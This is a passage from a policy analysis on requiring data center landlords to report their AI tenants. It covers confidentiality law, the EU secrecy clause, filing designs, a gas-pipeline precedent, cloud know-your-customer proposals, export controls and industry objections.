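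Under this test, a tenant's monthly energy use would very likely be exempt from release if the agency promised secrecy when it collected the figures. The Hut 8 tenant's name would probably be exempt too. CoreWeave's 526 megawatts at Helios would not be exempt, because Galaxy has announced that figure. An agency answering a request would have to check each lease in its register against what the companies had made public.

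Since 2016, agencies may generally withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts disagree about how much this restores the old test, but it would make figures from several years ago harder to withhold. A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify the company that submitted the data before releasing it, so that the company can object. When an operator files the report, that company is the landlord, which may care less than the tenant about keeping the data secret, so the regulator should notify both.

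Congress gave extra protection to information about critical infrastructure that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. Landlords can rarely use this protection, because their leases usually prevent them from volunteering information about tenants. State agencies are subject to their own states' public records laws, so a report to the California Energy Commission would not have the same protection as one to a federal agency.

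### Europe's secrecy clause

Article 5(5) of the 2024 regulation imposes a blanket secrecy rule on the EU's data center database, so nobody has to prove that a particular figure is sensitive.

The rule became controversial in April 2026. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), written for the journalism group Investigate Europe, reported that the Commission had added the clause after lobbying by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's suggested wording with the final text and calls Article 5(5) and the recital that explains it "essentially plagiarized".

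The Commission rejected the accusation of verbatim copying (AFP, *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact*, 2026). In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause as "unlawful" (Joyner and Schmidt, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*, 2026). Lawmakers then pressed for the coming rating rules to make each site's environmental data public (Pacheco, *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law*, 2026), but the final rules did so only in part.

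The near-identical wording suggests that the Commission did not consider which figures needed protection, although a clause is not wrong just because a company drafted it. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* notes that the rule leaves researchers with only national-level summaries. Legal scholars warn that a blanket rule may conflict with the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty on public access to environmental information. The treaty allows governments to protect commercial secrets, but not by withholding relevant information about emissions. EU law also requires authorities to weigh the public interest in each request.

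These objections apply only partly to reports on AI tenants. A tenant's name is not information about emissions, and the public can assess a building's environmental impact without it. Keeping electricity use secret is easier to challenge because the treaty lists energy among the factors that make information environmental. A European law on AI tenants could meet this objection by making each building's annual energy use public while keeping each tenant's monthly figures secret.

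That compromise works less well in buildings with one tenant, where the building's total is also the tenant's. The harm would still be small if the public saw only an annual average, which can hide a whole training run. A tenant could reasonably object to publishing monthly figures.

Strict secrecy also failed to persuade the largest cloud companies after the Netherlands published its forms. A regulator that shares tenants' data with other governments would therefore need a binding promise from those governments to keep it secret.

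### Filing less, later or not at all

Technical choices can protect tenants even if the legal safeguards fail. Some of them cost the regulator much more than others.

| Method | What it protects | What the regulator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only totals | Individual tenants, unless one dominates the total | Nothing, if it still receives exact figures |
| Filing in bands, such as 30 to 100 megawatts | Exact size and small changes | Most of its ability to check a declared training run |
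| Filing six months late | The timing of current runs | The chance to ask questions while a run is under way |
| Keeping records at the operator for inspection | Data that a thief could otherwise steal from a central database | The ability to notice a run nobody has declared |
| Storing names and power figures separately, linked by a code | The link between a developer and its power use | Very little, though staff need both files to add up a tenant's sites |

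Published totals can reveal the size of individual leases. Foley reports that Riot's two leases at Rockdale total 241 megawatts and that the newer one is for 191, so the other, with the chipmaker AMD, must be for 50. Tenants could do similar subtraction with a regulator's statistics. If three tenants in a region have 300, 60 and 40 megawatts and the regulator publishes the total of 400, the 60-megawatt tenant can subtract its own share and learn that its largest competitor has at most 340 megawatts, only 13% above the true figure. Statistical agencies avoid this by withholding a total when one or two companies account for most of it. There are so few large AI tenants that a regulator might be able to publish only national totals.

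Ranges are better suited to published data than to regulatory filings, where Estonia's proved unusable. Delays are also more useful for publication, because a regulator that learns of a 90-day run six months later has missed it.

Operators should promptly file exact figures with the regulator and withhold only the hourly readings, which would stay on their own systems. The regulator should store tenants' names separately from power figures. If it publishes anything, it should wait at least a year and omit totals that would let a tenant work out another tenant's figures.

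### The gas pipelines' customer index

American gas pipelines have to publish much of what data center landlords keep secret. Under a federal rule, 18 CFR 284.13, each interstate pipeline must post an index of its customers on the first business day of every quarter. The index covers firm contracts, which guarantee the customer a certain capacity. For each contract, it lists the customer's full legal name, the contract's dates and the largest quantity of gas the pipeline must carry or store for that customer in a day. It also lists any agent that manages the capacity and shows whether the customer is an affiliate of the pipeline company.

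A data center regulator could adapt the form with few changes, listing the tenant instead of the customer and reserved megawatts instead of the daily quantity. Naming affiliates and managing agents would help identify the companies behind a tenant such as Speedmatrix. Gas customers have had to accept this disclosure for decades. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission expanded the reporting rules in 2000, it accepted that disclosure might hurt some customers commercially but concluded that it would benefit the market as a whole. A federal appeals court upheld the reporting requirements in 2002.

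Like a landlord's list of tenants, the index can omit the actual user. A trading company may hold the pipeline contract and sell the gas to a factory that the index doesn't mention. Disclosure is better when a customer resells spare capacity, because the pipeline company must post the name of the company that takes it over. It knows the name because the new company contracts with the pipeline company. OpenAI, by contrast, can use Oracle's chips at Abilene without such a contract with Crusoe.

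Pipelines also post how much gas is scheduled to flow through each point on the network every day. They don't break the figures down by customer, but some points serve only one. Gas traders watch the daily flows into export terminals and can often tell within a day that a plant has stopped. AI developers would have the same reason to fear publication of daily or monthly power figures for their data centers. The gas market tolerates this disclosure because sudden outages move prices for everyone, but buyers of AI services don't need to know when a training run ends.

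The reasons for publishing also differ between pipelines and data centers. Pipelines often have few competitors, and federal law forbids them to favor some customers unduly, so customers need to see one another's contracts to detect favoritism. Data center landlords compete for tenants and can negotiate different rents, so a public list would not serve that purpose. A regulator looking for undeclared training runs needs the data but gains much less from making it public. Publishing a gas utility's reserved capacity also poses little risk to the utility, whereas a directory of AI developers' halls would help thieves.

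Publishing the filings would help oversight because outsiders could spot missing or wrong entries. A regulator could get some of this benefit by publishing only the names and capacities that companies have already announced and inviting corrections. Journalists who knew of a large lease missing from the list could ask why.

Some AI data centers may appear in the pipelines' index without any new law, because developers increasingly build gas-fired power plants on site. A firm contract for 10,000 dekatherms a day provides enough gas to generate roughly 45 to 60 megawatts around the clock, depending on the generators. If the data center's own company holds the contract, the index would give the company's name, the contract dates and the delivery point. The index would miss sites that buy gas through a utility or from a pipeline that operates within one state, as many in Texas can.

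## How the duty would fit with cloud providers' customer checks

A landlord's report would name only the company that signed the lease. If that company rents out its chips, it would have to identify its customers itself. Since 2023, researchers and governments have proposed several schemes that would make cloud providers check their customers and report some of them. The drafters designed these schemes for cloud companies, not colocation landlords, so a duty on landlords would duplicate them in some buildings and fill a gap in others.

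### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US Commerce Department regulate companies that sell large amounts of AI computing under rules modeled on those for banks. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. The computing companies would have to do much the same.

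The checks would begin at a threshold total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting it initially at the level of models such as GPT-4 and revising it regularly. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's bill into operations without looking at the customer's work. If the threshold were 2 × 10^25 operations, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a customer renting 10 megawatts of GB200s would reach it in about 17 days if the provider counted every chip-hour at peak speed.

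The provider would set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached 100% before the provider had finished its checks, the provider would cut off access. Some customers would reach the threshold even though their final model was below it, because experiments and repeated attempts can bring the total to two to four times the computation in the training run itself.

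The provider would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and of anyone who controls it or owns at least 25%, then check them against government registries. It would ask what the customer planned to use the computing for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that began to look like training when the customer had promised to run only finished models.

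Under the customer checks, cloud providers would report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include companies that are on an export blacklist, have unclear funding or ask for far more computing than the largest current models need. Providers would keep the records on everyone else. An American developer with clear ownership could therefore train a frontier model without being reported under these checks, whereas a landlord's report would list every major tenant.

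Egan and Heim left open whether to include companies that use their own chips, and thought that including them would probably require a new executive order. A year later, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, took a firmer position. They argued that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its computing internal, and that providers should record large domestic customers as well as foreign ones.

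### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed a narrower scheme in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal carried out Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. It applied to American sellers of "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing on which customers can run software of their choice.

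Each provider would have run an identity program that collected every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign owners. They would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or was last used, and certified each year that the program was up to date. The government would have received descriptions of these programs but would not have routinely received lists of customers.

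The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The American provider would have had to make sure each reseller ran a similar program, give the government a copy within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days of evidence that the reseller was not complying.

The last part would have required providers to tell the government when they knew that a purchase could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The bureau planned to define such models later, possibly by training compute. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability and willful ignorance, so providers could not have escaped the duty by avoiding the facts. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed.

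Only foreign customers would have triggered these reports, so Oracle would have had no reason to report OpenAI's work at Abilene. The bureau's separate September 2024 proposal on computing clusters would have covered Oracle's hardware there.

The January proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, and part of its legal basis is gone. A March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo continues the national emergency behind Order 13984, so the Commerce Department could still finalize identity checks on foreign cloud customers. According to the notice, Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 in January 2025. The training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from that order and would need a new source of authority.

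### Leased space under the 2024 definition

The 2024 definition required a service to provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and to let the customer run software of its choice. On an ordinary reading, floor space, power and cooling would not meet the first condition, because they support computers but do no computing.

The rest of the definition also suggests that colocation falls outside it. The bureau wrote that the customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware", but a colocation customer controls all of the servers. The word "typically" allows some exceptions, but the bureau's commentary explains that the definition is meant for services in which a third party gives the customer access to hardware the customer does not manage or control. A tenant with its own servers already has access to them.

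Order 13984 calls for identity checks on any foreigner who is a "lessee or sub-lessee" of a provider's products. Those products are rented computing, so a sub-lessee is a company that takes over part of a cloud account, not one that sublets part of a data hall.

Whether a company is a cloud provider depends on whether it controls the hardware, which the owner does not always do. A finance company that buys GPUs and leases them to a developer that runs them itself is probably not a cloud provider, because the developer controls the machines. A landlord that buys the servers and rents them whole to its only tenant probably is one. The bureau expressly included "bare metal" servers, physical machines that a provider dedicates to a single customer.

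Landlords that sell network connections are harder to classify. The bureau included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, and services that translate web addresses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include data centers and cloud providers, objected that customers can't run their own software on either. If those services count, a landlord's internet connection might count too. The landlord would then have to verify any foreign tenant that bought the connection, but it would learn nothing about the tenant's chips or customers.

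The coalition also pointed out that "direct provider" had no clear meaning, and presumed it meant a company that owns and operates both the facilities and the equipment. At Abilene, Crusoe and its partners own the facilities and Oracle owns the equipment. The proposal's other provisions make sense only if Oracle is the provider, because only Oracle has cloud customers to identify.

### California's vetoed cluster clauses

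California nearly enacted customer checks that were not limited to foreign customers. Its legislature approved SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI safety, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone who "operates a computing cluster". The bill defined a cluster as machines that were linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits a second, could together perform at least 10^20 operations a second, and could be used to train AI.

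The operator's duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep these records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request. It would also have had to be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

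The bill did not define who operates a cluster in a colocation building. A landlord could have met the shutdown requirement by cutting the power, but most of the other duties make sense only for a company whose customers log in to its machines. For example, operators would have had to keep the internet addresses from which customers used the cluster. Oracle would have been the operator at Abilene, and Crusoe almost certainly would not.

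A developer that ran its own cluster would have had no customer to check, but it would have faced the bill's separate duties for developers. Newsom objected that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models, and he did not single out the cluster clauses. The transparency law that California passed a year later left those clauses out.

### Export-control checks

Export law is the only one of these systems in force, and its checks focus on where the chips go. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance to help chip suppliers recognize buyers that might divert the chips. One warning sign was a data center that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run the chips. A companion statement warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with military intelligence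 or weapons uses.

A landlord's report would help because the supplier usually has to take the buyer's word for what the building can support. Suppose a company orders 5,000 H100s, which need about 7 megawatts, for a colocation site. If the landlord has reported a lease of 2 megawatts, officials would have a reason to ask where the rest of the chips will go.

In October 2024 the bureau extended its validated end-user program to foreign data centers, allowing approved sites to receive American chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to provide information about their current and prospective customers and accept inspections. The program's current status is uncertain because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 changed it and the Trump administration then announced it would not enforce that rule.

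The interim rule of November 2026 reaches further because it requires suppliers to ask how a data center checks who owns its customers. Its limit for companies from China and certain other countries is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or roughly 1 megawatt of IT load. Landlord reports covering only tenants above 10 megawatts would miss most of the tenancies that matter for this rule, which is another reason to collect the names of tenants above 1 megawatt.

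Landlords already have legal reasons to know what they host. According to a 2026 law-firm advisory on Mondaq, even an operator outside the United States may be liable if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users are in its building, including through a subtenant. The firm sells compliance advice, and liability depends heavily on what the operator knew. But US export rules forbid anyone to store or service an item knowing that its export broke the law. Civil fines can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

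Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to American chips from abroad. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill does not appear to have become law. The November rule addresses some of this access by controlling shipments to the data centers that provide it.

Other bills concern the chips. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in 2026, which would have the bureau require a way to track the location of exported AI chips. The committee also approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would write existing chip controls into law. The Senate included versions of both in its annual defense bill. Location tracking could show that a tenant had moved its chips out of a building, which a power meter cannot do reliably, but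 it would not show who was using them.

### Four ways to house the same cluster

The table shows who would report on or check a cluster that exceeds every threshold. The last column covers only chips that need an export license or fall under one of the exemptions.

| Arrangement | Landlord's tenant report | Egan and Heim | January 2024 proposal | SB 1047 | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
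| Developer rents cloud computing in the provider's own building | Nobody, unless operators must list their own use | Provider checks the developer | Provider checks the developer if it is foreign | Provider checks the developer | Supplier checks the provider and asks about its customers |
| Cloud provider leases a hall and rents the chips to a developer | Landlord names the cloud provider | Provider checks the developer | Provider checks the developer if it is foreign | Provider checks the developer | Supplier checks the provider and asks about its customers |
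| Developer puts its own servers in a landlord's hall | Landlord names the developer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Supplier checks the developer |
| Developer owns the building and the servers | Nobody, unless operators must list their own use | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Supplier checks the developer |

Cloud providers' customer checks would not cover a developer that runs its own servers in a landlord's hall, because it is not a cloud customer. A report from the landlord would add the most in this case, but it would also help when the tenant is a cloud company. If a tenant like Microsoft leased 300 megawatts, rented out 100 and trained its own models on the other 200, its customer checks would cover only the 100 it rented out, while the landlord would report all 300.

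A developer that owns its data centers and the computers in them would escape both the cloud checks and a list of tenants. The regulator could fix this by requiring operators to list themselves for any hall they use. Google would then report its own 237 megawatts at Omaha (Epoch AI's estimate), just as Crusoe reported Oracle's halls.

The second arrangement would produce two filings for one cluster. At Abilene, Crusoe would report Oracle's 824 megawatts, and Oracle might report its roughly 400,000 GPUs under a customer-check scheme. Each figure converts to about 10^21 operations a second, so a regulator that added the two would count the site's computing power twice, or three times if OpenAI also had to report the cluster.

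The American schemes also leave out some foreign clouds. The January 2024 proposal applied to services that an American company owned or that ran in the United States. Speedmatrix, the tenant in the Johor case, met neither condition.

### Three ways to combine the filings

In the simplest design, the landlord names its direct tenant and the tenant reports its own large customers to the regulator. Each company reports only what it knows, so Crusoe never sees Oracle's customer list. This would avoid one of the problems the coalition found in the 2024 proposal. Resellers treat their customer lists as valuable assets, and the coalition warned that having to share them with suppliers would cause significant commercial harm.

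The chain of reports breaks if a company in it falls below the reporting threshold. A cloud company with a 10-megawatt hall could sell 2 megawatts to each of five resellers that all served the same developer. Bank customers similarly split large deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress eventually made this a crime. A law on computing could also forbid customers to split purchases to avoid a report.

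A second design links the two filings with a shared identifier. The regulator would issue a number for each major tenancy when the landlord first reported it, and the landlord would pass the number to the tenant. Both would file under that number, but neither would see the other's filing. The landlord would report the reserved megawatts and monthly energy, and the tenant would report its chip models, chip counts and large customers.

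The regulator would notice if a tenant never filed, because the landlord's entry would have no matching report. Tenants would need a way to report that they had no large customers, since a cloud company with thousands of small ones might have nobody to name. Otherwise, the regulator could not tell whether the company had nothing to report or was evading the duty. To avoid double counting, the regulator would take national totals for power only from operators and totals for chips only from their owners.

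Identifiers would also link records kept by company with records kept by building. Heim and colleagues' scheme is organized by company, so a cloud provider might report one customer whose chips are in three landlords' halls. The provider would have to list the three tenancy numbers and say how many of the customer's chips were at each. A common company identifier, such as the 20-character code that financial regulators already use, would also help.

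Egan and Heim suggested that cloud providers share information with one another to catch a customer that splits its orders among them. They recognized that American antitrust law might restrict this, and proposed a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers that two providers share. If every provider and landlord reported its customers to the regulator under common identifiers, the regulator could find customers that split their orders without competitors exchanging information.

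The third design exempts the landlord when the tenant files as a cloud provider. It would save the most paperwork but remove the regulator's only independent check. A cloud company could report only 5,000 of its 20,000 chips, and the regulator would have no meter readings from the landlord to compare with the report. If the cloud scheme covered only foreign customers, as the 2024 proposal did, halls that served American developers would also go unreported.

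A landlord would also need proof that its tenant had filed. If a letter from the tenant were enough, a dishonest company could easily disappear from both lists. The 2024 proposal had a different exemption, for providers with a good program for deterring abuse. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, the think tank was studying whether groups of providers could run such programs together. Shared programs might suit small cloud companies checking for hackers, but they would not show how much power a tenant was using.

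The shared identifier is the best of the three options, provided that tenants also report their large customers. The regulator could still exempt landlords from questions about chips and end users that their tenants had already answered. It would need to penalize tenants that did not file. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators barely enforced banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and that compliance was low until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

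### Industry's objections

Companies complained most about the cost of the 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department estimated that verifying a customer would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, and that the whole rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition responded with a 2022 survey of banks, in which one customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

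Both estimates may be right for different customers. A check could plausibly take twenty minutes for someone opening a small account, while a bank's review of a company with complicated ownership can take months. Under a reporting duty, landlords would mainly be checking companies with complicated ownership, but very few of them. A 10-megawatt tenant pays about $19 million a year in rent at the going rate of about $1.9 million per megawatt. A $4,500 review would cost less than 0.03% of that, and the landlord would normally do much of the work anyway before signing the lease.

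Delay is a more serious problem for cloud providers than for landlords, because a developer that wants to rent spare chips next week cannot wait 210 days. A landlord can do its checks while it builds the data hall, and reporting the tenant after signing would not hold up the lease.

Estimates of who would be covered also varied widely. The department counted between 25 and 1,837 affected companies. The coalition thought the definition better matched an industry category with more than 17,000, and warned that it could include blogging platforms and online storage. CTA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, wanted to exclude content delivery networks and blockchain services, and warned that excessive regulation could drive small companies out of business. A threshold in megawatts would address most of these problems. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers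 worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, only a minority of which hosted AI hardware in 2023. The number has grown since then, but small web hosts would still fall far below the threshold.

The coalition also doubted that identity checks would work. It cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers was unlikely to reduce abuse by malicious foreign actors. That conclusion is about hackers, who can rent a server for a few hours and move on. A company that needs thousands of chips for months is much easier to identify, because it has to sign contracts, arrange financing and pay large bills. The objection is stronger when the customer is an intermediary such as Megaspeed, which can pass an identity check under its own name while someone else uses the chips.

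Providers also said they could not report what customers were training. The coalition said cloud companies have no way to monitor customers' work and lack the staff to interpret it, so they should be able to rely on customers' own statements. Some large providers already collect signals that could identify training, but landlords asked about training on a form would mostly be guessing.

The most reasonable objection to adding landlords would be duplication. A cloud company that leased halls from ten landlords would appear in ten reports and still have to file its own. The shared identifier reduces the burden, because no company would have to report the same fact twice. Keeping the hacking checks and the AI reports in separate regulations also helps. BSA, a software trade association, asked the Commerce Department to do this because the two executive orders behind them were so different. Landlords'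 reports belong with the AI rules, since hackers who rent a few servers would never appear in them.

Finally, the coalition warned that customers would leave American cloud companies for foreign ones that ask fewer questions. A duty on landlords would have less of this effect within a country because it applies to the building. A developer that switched to a foreign cloud company in the same data hall would not avoid the landlord's report. To avoid it, the developer would have to move the work to a data center abroad, where export checks would still apply to restricted chips.
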